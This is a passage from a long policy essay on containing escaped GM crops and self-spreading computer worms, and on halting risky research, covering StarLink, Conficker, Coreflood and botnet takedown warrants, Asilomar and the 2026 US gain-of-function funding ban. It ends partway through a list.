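GAO cites two estimates of what StarLink cost maize growers. One is $26 million to $288 million in lost revenue. The other, based on a comparison with the price of sorghum, a close substitute, is that StarLink lowered the maize price by 6.8 per cent for a year. American maize sales were worth about $15 billion at the time, so a fall of that size would have cost growers roughly $1 billion. The estimates differ so widely because it is hard to separate the effect of StarLink from those of good harvests and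 foreign competition. Sales to Japan, the largest customer, fell by more than 20 per cent, partly for reasons other than StarLink. In 2003 Aventis and its seed partners agreed to pay $110 million to farmers who had not grown StarLink.

After the recalls made the news, people reported that maize products had made them ill. CDC's *Investigation of Human Health Effects* (2001) examined reports from 51 people. The investigators excluded 23, for instance when others at the same meal had also fallen ill, which suggested an infection. The other 28 had symptoms consistent with an allergic reaction, and 17 gave blood samples.

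A government laboratory then tested the blood for antibodies to Cry9C of the IgE type, which triggers immediate allergic reactions. For comparison, it tested 21 samples taken before anyone had grown StarLink. A result counted as positive if it was at least two and a half times the average of those older samples, and none of the 17 came close. The same method correctly identified people with allergies to cats, grass and peanuts.

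The CDC found no evidence that Cry9C had caused the reactions but could not rule it out. Nobody had a blood sample from a person known to be allergic to Cry9C, so the laboratory could not confirm that the test would detect such an allergy. Some people also have food allergies without detectable IgE. The result makes a widespread problem unlikely but is weaker evidence against rare cases.

Aventis asked the EPA to approve StarLink for food retroactively, and Aventis CropScience (2000) argued that there was "reasonable certainty of no harm" at the levels people were eating. But the EPA's scientific advisers could not identify a safe maximum level, so the legal limit stayed at zero, according to a news story in GMWatch's *EPA rejects biotech corn as human food*. The CDC's result did not reassure grain importers in Japan and South Korea, according to a Reuters report in GMWatch's *StarLink report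 unscientific, doesn't absolve, fails to soothe*.

The recall removed the maize, and USDA tests in 2006 and 2007 found no trace of the protein. The EPA never again licensed a crop for feed alone, and it began requiring developers of pesticidal crops to supply a quick test.

### LibertyLink 601 rice

In July 2006 Bayer told the USDA that it had found one of its experimental varieties, LibertyLink 601, in ordinary American long-grain rice. Bayer had engineered the variety to tolerate a weedkiller and had never sold it. The government put the level at about six grains in 10,000. By the rule above, an inspector would need to sample about 5,000 grains to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, and one who sampled only 400 would miss it about four times out of five.

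USDA and the Food and Drug Administration announced in August that the rice posed no risk to health, but Japan banned American long-grain rice and the EU required tests that turned back many shipments. This effectively ended a trade that had accounted for up to a tenth of American long-grain exports. Farmers who sued Bayer claimed that falling futures prices had cost growers about $150 million within four days of the announcement. An environmental group that campaigns against such crops later estimated the worldwide cost, including tests, recalls and lost markets, at between $741 million and $1.285 billion. The eventual settlement was of a similar size, with Bayer agreeing in 2011 to pay up to $750 million to about 11,000 farmers in five states.

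USDA investigated for a year how the rice had escaped. Both the engineered rice and the variety it turned up in had grown at the same research station in Louisiana, but investigators could not establish whether seed had been mixed or pollen had crossed there. USDA took no enforcement action against Bayer or the station.

On 24 November 2006, three months after announcing the discovery, USDA approved LibertyLink 601 because it closely resembled a rice the department had already cleared. Critics objected that a company could apparently let a crop escape and then have it legalized. USDA's reasoning fit its view that the rice was harmless, but the approval did little for exporters because American law does not bind Japan or the EU.

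The unapproved maize Event 32 caused much less trouble in 2008, although farmers had planted seed containing traces of it on about 72,000 acres. It was very similar to a maize that Japan and other customers already accepted, and USDA quickly told them so. GAO found no detectable economic effect. The market losses evidently depended more on what importers had already approved than on how much had escaped.

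### Creeping bentgrass in Oregon

Creeping bentgrass, a turf grass used on golf courses, can grow without cultivation. It is perennial, has tiny seeds and breeds with wild relatives. Monsanto and the lawn-care company Scotts engineered a variety that survives the weedkiller glyphosate, and Scotts grew about 400 acres of it in Jefferson County, Oregon.

When the fields flowered in 2003, EPA scientists set out ordinary bentgrass plants around them and later tested the seedlings. Watrud and colleagues reported in 2004 that pollen had fertilized plants up to 21 kilometres (13 miles) away, though most crosses occurred within about 2 kilometres. Windstorms that summer also scattered seed. Newsweek's *USDA Agrees to Not Regulate Genetically Modified Grass* also gives 13 miles for the seed, but that may be the pollen figure repeated by mistake. In 2007 Scotts paid $500,000, the legal maximum, for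 breaking the rules at its trial sites.

In 2010 landowners found the grass in irrigation canals in Malheur County, on the other side of the state. It had crossed the Snake River from a Scotts field in Idaho. Lies (2011), in *Scotts unveils eradication plan for GMO bentgrass*, reports that company staff had watched the Idaho side for years without seeing an escape near the river, while plants had been growing in Oregon for at least two years. Scotts began a removal campaign, but glyphosate, one of the few weedkillers that farmers can use near water, does not kill this grass. Canals also carry seed and broken stems downstream. The grass was therefore a poor candidate for eradication under Bomford and O'Brien's conditions.

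USDA then made an agreement with Scotts, which promised not to sell the grass and to help local people manage it. *Farmers challenge USDA's GMO bentgrass plan* (Ellis, 2016) describes a March 2016 meeting where about 50 farmers and irrigation officials complained that the company was leaving them with its problem. In January 2017 USDA stopped regulating the grass. The *Record of Decision* from APHIS, the department's plant-health agency, explains that the agency's authority covered only plant pests, meaning organisms that injure other plants. A grass that blocks ditches and resists a weedkiller can be a serious nuisance without meeting that definition.

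Malheur County had declared the grass a noxious weed in 2016. EcoWatch's *USDA Grants Final Approval for Monsanto/Scotts’ Genetically Engineered Grass* quotes opponents of the decision, who complained that control would now fall to individual farmers and landowners and said the grass was impossible to eradicate. Six months later, Scotts claimed "significant progress" in removing it, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Scotts reports ‘significant progress’ in eliminating GE bentgrass* (2017). Both sides had an interest in their version. High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon* reports that the grass was still growing there but had not caused the catastrophe some campaigners had predicted. Few public accounts have followed it since about 2018, so its present extent is uncertain.

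### The orange petunias of 2017

Petunias do not naturally make orange pigment. In the 1980s, German scientists added a maize gene that let them make it. Teemu Teeri, a plant scientist at the University of Helsinki, remembered this work when he noticed orange petunias in a public planter. Tilli and Welling (2017), of the Finnish food safety authority Evira, record that the agency learned of his suspicion on 15 March 2017. Tests found the engineered gene in one seed lot and eight plant varieties. Nobody has publicly explained how the research plants got into commercial breeding.

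Evira ordered the plants and seed destroyed, but stated in the same notice, reproduced by Right to Know, that the petunias "do not cause any risk to people or the environment". In Switzerland, the government research institute Agroscope (2017) found that every orange petunia it analysed was engineered, and the authorities stopped sales. The American list of affected varieties had reached 35 by June, according to Greenhouse Grower's *Genetically Modified Petunia Update*. Growers threw away large numbers of plants that most of them had bought in good faith. A German breeder then asked USDA to deregulate the petunias, which it did in 2021, but they remain unapproved in the EU.

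### What the recalls protect

People who defend such recalls usually start with consent. Some shoppers avoid engineered food for religious or environmental reasons, or because they distrust the safety checks. They cannot recognize it by sight, so their right to choose means little if unapproved crops can enter the food supply without consequence. Recalls also matter to farmers. The rice growers had not planted LibertyLink 601 but lost customers because of it, and they could win those customers back only through testing and removal.

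Defenders also worry about regulators' authority. If a company only has to show that its crop was harmless after the crop has escaped, it has less reason to pay for safety studies beforehand. The CDC's difficulties with StarLink support this point, since its investigators had to test for an allergy that nobody had studied properly before people ate the maize.

Critics reply that most of these recalls removed plants because of their legal status and did not protect anyone's health. Destroying the plants also hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as the petunia growers, and may suggest to the public that the plants were dangerous. Critics consider the trade argument partly circular, because importers refuse traces that their law forbids, and the resulting losses are then treated as evidence that traces are harmful. If the law had tolerated even 0.1 per cent in food, the rice at 0.06 per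 cent might have passed.

Some of these cases support removal better than others. StarLink raised a specific health question that nobody could answer in 2000, so the recall was reasonable even though the CDC later found no allergy. The rice recall is harder to defend on health grounds, but exporters needed it as long as their customers refused the grain. The case for destroying the petunias is weakest, because the authority that ordered it saw no risk, nobody eats petunias, and the harm to consent was slight. A regulator can punish an unlawful release and still leave a harmless plant alone, as USDA's 2007 policy allows, but this protects its authority only if the penalty is large enough to matter. Scotts's fine of $500,000, the maximum, was far less than what Bayer paid to settle with the rice farmers, who could sue because they had lost money.

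### New rules for gene-edited plants

Gene editing can make a small change to a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. The result may be identical to a natural mutation. If so, a laboratory can detect the change but can't tell how it arose. Inspectors then have to rely on breeders' records, and zero tolerance becomes much harder to enforce.

In the United States, a 2020 rule exempted some edited plants from USDA regulation. A federal court struck the rule down in December 2024, and USDA formally restored the older regulations in June 2025 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *APHIS Amends Regulations to Conform to Vacatur of SECURE Rule*). These apply mainly to plants made with genetic material from plant pests, so an edited plant without any may fall outside them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expected a further rule in 2026. In May of that year, USDA asked for comments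 on replacing the system. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell quotes USDA's view that engineered plants had not shown materially different risks from conventional ones.

England began allowing approved gene-edited plants under 2025 regulations. Shops in Scotland and Wales may sell food from these plants, but farmers there may not grow them (Defra, *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation*, 2026).

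The EU adopted its own rules in June 2026. The European Commission says they will apply from 17 July 2028 and that edited plants remain under the existing law until then. Plants that conventional breeding could also have produced will then count as category 1. Once officials verify this, farmers can grow them much like any other variety. Organic farmers may not use them, but accidental traces that nobody could reasonably have avoided will not break the organic rules, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*.

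Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make insecticides cannot qualify for category 1, and the new rules do not cover plants with genes from unrelated species. StarLink, LibertyLink 601 and the bentgrass would therefore still need full approval in Europe, as would the orange petunias, because they carry a maize gene.

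## Removing self-spreading software from other people's computers

A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can't be recalled the way a food company recalls maize from shops, because the copies run on computers that belong to thousands or millions of strangers. Most of the owners don't know their computers are infected, and the people who best understand how to remove the worm usually have no right to access those computers.

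### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the appeal court that later heard his case, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He meant the worm to spread without drawing attention, and it destroyed no files.

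Morris's worm checked whether a machine already had a copy before installing itself. Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive answer to keep the worm out, so he made it ignore the answer one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would reach machines that already had a copy. Copies accumulated until the machines were too slow to use, and by the next morning the worm had affected universities and military laboratories across the United States.

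Many administrators disconnected their computers from the network and restarted them. A restart cleared the worm from memory, but an unrepaired machine was soon reinfected once it went back online. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analyzed the worm overnight, and the Berkeley team had the first repairs ready in about twelve hours. They sent the instructions over the network, so sites that had disconnected could not receive them. Some sites had also shut down their e-mail because the worm used it to get in. Morris himself had asked a friend at Harvard to post an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but network congestion delayed the message until it was too late to help.

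Disconnecting was a sensible choice for each site because it stopped the worm from spreading further. But administrators had no way to reach one another except the network, and many did not know whom to telephone.

The Morris worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 machines. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later recalled that this figure came from someone guessing that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected ten per cent of them. Other estimates were nearer 2,000.

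In January 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking. The judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The appeal court upheld the conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove that he meant to enter the computers without permission, but not that he meant to damage them. On that reading, releasing a worm with good intentions is also illegal.

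The US defence research agency DARPA responded within weeks by funding the first Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team ran a telephone hotline and kept a list of experts it could call, so advice could reach people who had gone offline.

### Four ways to respond

The main options for responders to later worms have included patching computers and blocking the worm's traffic. A patch repairs the flaw that lets the worm in. It protects clean machines whose owners install it, but it does not remove a worm already inside. Networks can block the worm's traffic without touching anyone's computer, although Moore and colleagues' simulations showed that the blocking has to be fast and extensive.

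Many newer worms wait for instructions from whoever released them. The infected machines form a botnet, a network of computers under someone else's control. If responders seize or block the channel that carries the instructions, the controller can no longer use the machines to steal passwords or attack websites. However, the software stays on the machines and may keep spreading by itself.

The remaining option is to delete the software remotely, often by sending it an uninstall command that its author built in. This can remove the software without the owner's help, but it means running a command on a stranger's computer. The antivirus company F-Secure explained in 2011 that antivirus companies don't do this because the law treats it as unauthorised use.

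### Denying Conficker its author

Microsoft released an urgent patch for a flaw in Windows on 23 October 2008. Conficker, a worm that used the flaw, appeared four weeks later. One security firm estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Millions of computers with counterfeit copies of Windows were also exposed, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

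Each infected computer generated a new list of 250 domain names every day, with endings such as .com and .org, and tried to contact them for instructions. The software's author could work out the same list, register one of the names and use it to send instructions to the machines. But researchers soon worked out the list too, and began registering the names first.

FireEye, a security firm, had tried this a few months earlier against a botnet called Srizbi, but it ran short of money after about two weeks and the criminals regained control of the infected computers. The work against Conficker was almost as fragile at first, with a small company, Support Intelligence, paying to register 500 names a day. In February 2009 the registries, the organisations that manage the endings of internet names, agreed to block the names. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, says they agreed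 to this at a meeting in Atlanta with researchers, the FBI and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. Microsoft also offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of Conficker's author. The volunteers became known as the Conficker Working Group.

Within weeks the author released a version that produced 50,000 domain names a day under 110 endings, most of them national ones like .br for Brazil. It would start using them on 1 April. ICANN's staff and the volunteers had less than three weeks to persuade about a hundred registries to block the names. Some national registries refused to act without a court order, and some of the names already belonged to legitimate websites.

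The longer list made the blocking much harder to organise, but it also made a single mistake less serious. Under the old system, every infected machine tried all 250 names, so one unblocked name could reach every machine. A machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, so one missed name would reach about 1 per cent of those machines in a day, and ten would reach about 10 per cent.

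The new version had another way around the blocking, however, because infected machines could pass updates directly to each other. In April, some of these machines installed fake antivirus software designed to frighten their owners into paying for it. The Rendon Group thought the author had probably rented the machines to a criminal gang.

The group's members thought they had succeeded in keeping the author from controlling the botnet. They had done so for most of the machines, but the author moved nearly a million of them to the new version. The judgement also comes largely from the responders, since the study was based on interviews with 15 members, who then reviewed the draft. Some researchers suspected that the publicity had scared the author off, or that the author never meant to do more. Still, the blocking removed the easiest way to use several million computers for an attack, and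 it put little burden on anyone outside the group.

### Machines that nobody cleaned

Blocking the domain names did not remove Conficker from infected computers. It also did not stop the worm from spreading, because Conficker needed no instructions to infect another machine. One early estimate was 15 million infected computers, which other researchers thought too high. A year after the worm's release, its two oldest versions were still on somewhere between 5 and 13 million computers. The range is wide because researchers count internet addresses, and hundreds of office computers may share one address while a single home computer may use several in a week.

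The number fell slowly after that. In 2015, six years after the blocking began, Hadi Asghari and two colleagues at Delft University of Technology found nearly a million machines still infected. They compared countries and found that the national centres some governments had set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. A commonly quoted estimate for 2019 was about 500,000. More recent totals are harder to find. Much of the decline probably came from people replacing old computers.

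Conficker used little computing power, so owners had no obvious reason to suspect it, and it blocked the websites of antivirus companies. It also hid on USB drives, so a company could clean its network and then reinfect it by plugging in an infected drive. The Conficker Working Group published removal tools but could not make anyone use them. Some members later wished they had worked with internet providers from the start to clean infected computers, while others thought complete removal had never been realistic.

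### The worm that removed another worm

One apparent solution is to release a second worm that enters by the same route, removes the first and repairs the flaw. Someone tried this in August 2003, a week after a worm called Blaster began infecting Windows computers around the world. The second worm, called Welchia or Nachi, entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch and was set to remove itself in 2004.

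Welchia caused serious disruption, in some places probably more than Blaster had. It sent out so many test signals to find machines to repair that it clogged the networks it was supposed to protect. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and it infected cash machines at two banks. In September it got into the State Department's computers, and for several hours officials could not check visa applicants against the government's watch list.

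The case for counter-worms is that owners often ignore patches and nothing else reaches neglected machines as quickly. But a counter-worm has to spread about as fast as the original to catch up with it, and a worm's rapid search for new machines causes much of the disruption. A patch may also break a program that a hospital or factory depends on, which is why administrators test patches before installing them. If the counter-worm has a fault, as Morris's worm did, its author can't call it back.

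Before the first American operation to shut down a botnet remotely, experts had warned for years that such "good samaritan" programs could do large, unintended damage, according to Techdirt's *FBI Hijacks Botnet, With Court Order… Then Issues Kill Signal To Millions* (2011). Similar doubts apply to proposals to set one AI system against another. The governments that later removed software from private computers sent a command they had tested to machines that were already infected, and did not let anything spread.

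### Coreflood

The malicious program Coreflood had been recording people's keystrokes for almost a decade, and criminals used the passwords it captured to empty bank accounts. In April 2011 the US government sued 13 unnamed people for fraud and illegal interception of communications. It seized five control servers and 29 domain names under warrants, and a federal court in Connecticut issued a temporary restraining order that let the government put its own server in their place. When infected computers in the United States contacted this server for instructions, it sent a command that made Coreflood stop running.

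The command stopped Coreflood without deleting anything, so the program started again whenever the owner restarted the computer, asked for instructions and received another order to stop. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, this gave antivirus companies time to catch up, because the criminals had been updating Coreflood to stay ahead of them. Officials also promised not to look at anything stored on the computers.

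Owners of infected computers learned of the Coreflood operation only afterwards, mostly through their internet providers. The FBI said in a statement, quoted in Krebs on Security's *U.S. Government Takes Down Coreflood Botnet* (2011), that owners could opt out "if for some reason they want to keep Coreflood running". According to a summary from York University, the judge justified the order by the "continuing and substantial injury" that Coreflood would otherwise do to the owners.

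The Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* (2011) says that a hospital network with about 2,000 infected computers could investigate and repair them without rushing to stop further theft. The department claimed that the Coreflood botnet had shrunk by nearly 90 per cent in the United States, but eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently* explains that this figure measured requests to the server, which fell from about 800,000 to under 100,000. One computer could send several requests a day, and the number of infected machines was unknown.

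By June the FBI had also sent about 19,000 uninstall commands, but only to the computers of 24 organisations and other victims that had agreed in writing. According to Krebs on Security (2011), none reported any harm. The FBI then asked to switch off its server, which took a lot of staff time to monitor. Coreflood would start running again on any computer that still had it, but the criminals could not collect the stolen data because the government held the domain names.

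### Warrants that cover the whole country

The government obtained the Coreflood order under laws against fraud and interception, which do not cover every kind of hacking. The alternative was a search warrant, but a judge could normally issue one only for property in the judge's own district. The Justice Department argued that a large botnet might require warrants in all 94 federal districts at once, which was impossible in practice. The courts changed the rule in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that one judge can now authorise remote searches across the country if hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts. Officers must make "reasonable efforts" to tell the owners, but a court can let them delay.

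The government used such a warrant in April 2021, after hackers had broken into thousands of Microsoft Exchange e-mail servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let an intruder return. Web shells do not spread by themselves, but these raised the same problem as Conficker, because the owners of hundreds of servers had failed to remove them despite weeks of warnings. The FBI copied one hacking group's web shells as evidence and sent each a command to delete itself. The Justice Department (2021) said agents identified each web shell by its exact location so that the command would delete nothing else. They did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other hacking tools, so the servers remained open to attack until their owners acted. Afterwards the FBI e-mailed the owners or asked their internet providers to notify them.

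In January 2025 the government announced that it had removed software that did spread, a version of PlugX that copied itself onto USB drives. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used it to steal information. Sekoia, a French security company, found that the software would delete itself on command. The FBI tested the command to check that it didn't affect the computers' normal functions or collect the owners' files. Between August 2024 and 3 January 2025 the FBI obtained nine warrants in Pennsylvania, probably because such warrants normally last only 14 days. It removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. Internet providers again notified the owners, in some cases months after the deletion.

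Sekoia let each country's authorities decide whether to use the deletion command on machines in their territory. Ten countries went ahead, and responders sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*.

In April 2026 the FBI went beyond deleting software and repaired home and small-office routers whose settings Russian military hackers had changed to intercept passwords and e-mails. Under an order from a court in Pennsylvania, it collected evidence from routers in more than 23 states, restored their settings and closed the route the hackers had used. Closing that route mattered because an earlier clean-up, which the government announced in January 2024, had left routers open to reinfection if their owners restarted them without taking further steps. The Justice Department said that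 the FBI had tested its commands on the affected models and that owners could undo the changes with the reset button, but it did not say how many routers were involved. Internet providers again passed on the notice.

Two other operations against botnets in 2026 left the software on the infected devices, as far as the published accounts show. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) describes how the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure behind four botnets in March. The botnets were made up of more than three million devices, such as routers and web cameras. On 31 August, several governments and the security company CrowdStrike cut off the operator of Sality, which had been spreading since 2003. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports that the operation isolated over 15,000 machines. A non-profit group is now working with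 internet providers to find the owners, who still have to remove the software themselves. Responders to Conficker in 2009 also had to rely largely on owners to clean their machines.

### The case against nationwide warrants

The civil-liberties objection mostly concerns what these powers could become, since the known operations have apparently done no harm. Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, welcomes the results but argues that a search warrant is the wrong tool. Warrants exist for criminal investigations, whereas these operations enter innocent victims' computers to repair them. A single judge hears only the government's side, usually in secret, and rules on probable cause without having to decide whether the command is safe. British officials once used general warrants to search any house they liked, and in response the US Constitution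 requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched. A single warrant covering every infected computer in the country looks uncomfortably similar to a general warrant.

Edgar worries more that the government justifies deletion by treating the code as property used in a crime. The same reasoning could cover file-sharing programs, or encryption software if Congress ever banned it.

The government replies that its warrants are specific because they name the exact code and describe the devices it may enter, even if nobody knows where those devices are. It has also argued that telling owners in advance would warn the hackers, who could then destroy evidence or change their methods. Some lawyers think the government may not need a warrant. Zeitlin (2015), in *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment*, concludes that it could do more on infected computers than it had so far, without conducting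 a search or seizure under the Fourth Amendment. Accepting this view would make the operations easier to defend in court, but it would also remove the review by a judge that the government now cites as a safeguard.

The FBI still needs a judge's approval to hack into computers, although some critics overstate its power. A law professor quoted by SC Magazine said the FBI could now hack into computers "at will". The part of the rule used for botnets applies only to computers that someone has already damaged, so file-sharing would not qualify today. Edgar accepts this but argues that the rule could be expanded. The courts expanded it in 2016 through their own rule-making process, without a vote in Congress to approve it.

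Edgar's criticism of the oversight is harder to answer. Almost all the evidence that these operations were harmless comes from the agencies that ran them, and owners who don't know that the FBI has accessed their router are unlikely to blame the FBI if the router fails. Edgar proposes a law that would limit such operations to hijacked devices, let courts take independent technical advice, and require the government to audit each operation and report its mistakes to the court. The Coreflood case came closer to this proposal than the cases involving warrants have. The first order was temporary, so the government had to return to the court within two weeks to ask for an extension. It brought figures on what the operation had achieved and asked for only 30 more days.

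## Halting the research or production behind an escape

The laboratory or factory behind an escape can cause another even after the first is cleared up. To prevent that, a government can halt the whole line of work, halt only the riskiest part, or let all the work continue under conditions.

A complete halt is the easiest to define, but it stops harmless projects too, so people ask for exemptions almost at once. A partial halt spares most of the work, but researchers need to be able to tell beforehand whether an experiment falls under it. Letting work continue under safety conditions disrupts it the least, but inspectors have to check that the conditions are met for as long as the work goes on. Staff at the Birmingham smallpox laboratory, for example, regularly broke its rule about safety cabinets.

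All three also depend on having some power over the people doing the work. Vermeer argues that knowledge is much harder to govern than physical assets, and that effective controls mostly focus on physical assets. In biology, that power has usually come from grant money, so most halts have not bound privately funded laboratories.

### The scientists' call of 1974 and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment even though nothing had escaped and nobody was ill.

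In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but nobody is known to have defied it. The field was small, its leaders had signed, and they asked for a delay only until an international meeting could discuss the risks.

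About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that increased with the estimated risk, though the estimates were largely guesswork. Laboratories would use physical barriers and, for riskier experiments, bacteria too weak to survive outside. A few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous pathogens, would remain off limits. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda, and critics complained that scientists had reduced the question to one they could answer themselves.

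The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical confinement, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. NIH could withdraw grants from laboratories that broke the rules, but companies followed them voluntarily. NIH also relied heavily on the honesty of grant holders. In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco used a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, before NIH had certified it. They destroyed the resulting material, and the public learned of the breach months later from *Science*.

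### The Cambridge moratorium

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. After public hearings in the summer of 1976, the city council, led by Mayor Alfred Vellucci, asked for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work and later extended it. Work at the two lower levels could continue.

The city then appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked with recombinant DNA. They included a nun from a local hospital, a heating-oil dealer, a doctor and a structural engineer. The board heard scientists from both sides and in January 1977 unanimously recommended allowing P3 work with extra safeguards. The next month, the council passed an ordinance that banned P4 work, created a local committee to oversee laboratories, and made the NIH guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever funded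 it.

The Cambridge moratorium moved some research elsewhere. Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a Harvard researcher, continued her experiments at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, then returned when Cambridge allowed them again. In the long run the rules evidently did not drive the industry away, since Cambridge became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. Some companies may even have preferred a city that had already settled its rules, though its universities were probably a bigger attraction.

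### Why NIH relaxed its guidelines

The common laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, turned out to be unlikely to cause an epidemic. Scientists had grown it in laboratories since the 1920s, and when volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared from their bodies within days. In 1977 infectious disease specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a dangerous pathogen.

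NIH scientists also tested the original fear. They put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Critics pointed out that some purified forms of the DNA did infect mice when injected, so the experiment did not settle every case. But the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and again in 1980, and within a few years most routine experiments needed no special approval.

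The polyoma experiment needed a maximum-containment laboratory, which took time to prepare. Strict rules can delay the research that would show whether they are necessary, so a moratorium should probably exempt tightly contained tests of the risk.

### Ice-minus bacteria

*Pseudomonas syringae*, a common bacterium on leaves, makes a protein that helps ice form. Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for it. He hoped these "ice-minus" bacteria would crowd out the ordinary kind and protect crops from light frosts. Similar bacteria also occur naturally, but some ecologists worried that replacing the ordinary bacteria over large areas might affect rainfall, because the ordinary bacteria may help ice form in clouds.

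NIH approved a small outdoor trial of genetically engineered bacteria in 1983. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, and several environmental groups sued, and a federal judge blocked the trial in May 1984 because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. An appeals court upheld that decision in 1985 but let NIH go on approving other trials. Both rulings concerned the inadequate assessment, so neither court had to find that the bacteria were dangerous.

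Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company that planned to sell the bacteria, got EPA permission for a strawberry trial in Monterey County. Residents learned of it late, and in early 1986 the county temporarily banned the trial. The EPA then suspended the permit and fined the company because it had injected the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission. Local opposition and another court challenge also delayed Lindow's trial at Tulelake, in northern California.

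The company finally sprayed a plot in Brentwood, in a different county, on 24 April 1987. Vandals had pulled up most of the plants the night before, and staff had replanted them. Newspapers printed pictures of a scientist spraying strawberries in a hooded protective suit and respirator, which state rules required. Reporters stood nearby in ordinary clothes. Lindow's team planted its potatoes a few days later, and vandals damaged that plot too.

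The bacteria stayed almost entirely within the plots and reduced frost damage. The company never sold them, partly because of the cost of registering them as a pesticide. The first trial came almost four years after its original approval, even without a moratorium, because opponents could contest each permission separately. The delay had some benefits. In 1986 the federal government published its first framework for dividing the oversight of biotechnology between agencies, and the EPA had time to work out what to monitor.

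### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu pass between ferrets through the air. In January 2012, influenza researchers declared a voluntary moratorium on such work, which was planned for 60 days but lasted a year.

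In mid-2014 several accidents at US government laboratories became public. CDC staff had handled anthrax that colleagues had failed to kill, and dozens may have been exposed. Another CDC laboratory had sent out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved gain-of-function experiments.

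That October the White House stopped new federal funding for work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. MERS is a severe disease caused by a relative of the SARS virus. The White House also asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. Tests on natural strains could generally continue, and agency heads could exempt urgent work. NIH identified 21 affected projects and later let 10 proceed.

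The pause ended in December 2017, after expert meetings and a long study of risks and benefits. Under a new procedure, the health department would review proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before funding them. In 2019 *Science* reported that the department had approved two bird-flu projects without announcing it, both run by the scientists whose ferret experiments had started the dispute. The pause had therefore produced a review procedure, but outsiders could not easily check how it was used.

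### From the 2025 order to the 2026 ban

The Biden administration issued broader rules in May 2024. They followed the Covid-19 pandemic and concerns about US-funded experiments in Wuhan, China, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, a *Science* article reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that he gave the rules an A minus, but he was disappointed that the government would still tell the public so little about the research it reviewed.

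President Trump replaced this approach the day before the rules were due to take effect. His executive order of 5 May 2025 ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). Agencies also had to suspend such work within the United States until a new policy was ready, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain of Function Research*. The order allowed 120 days to write the policy, but the policy took more than 14 months.

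The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, permanently bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of life's normal molecules;
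2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection;
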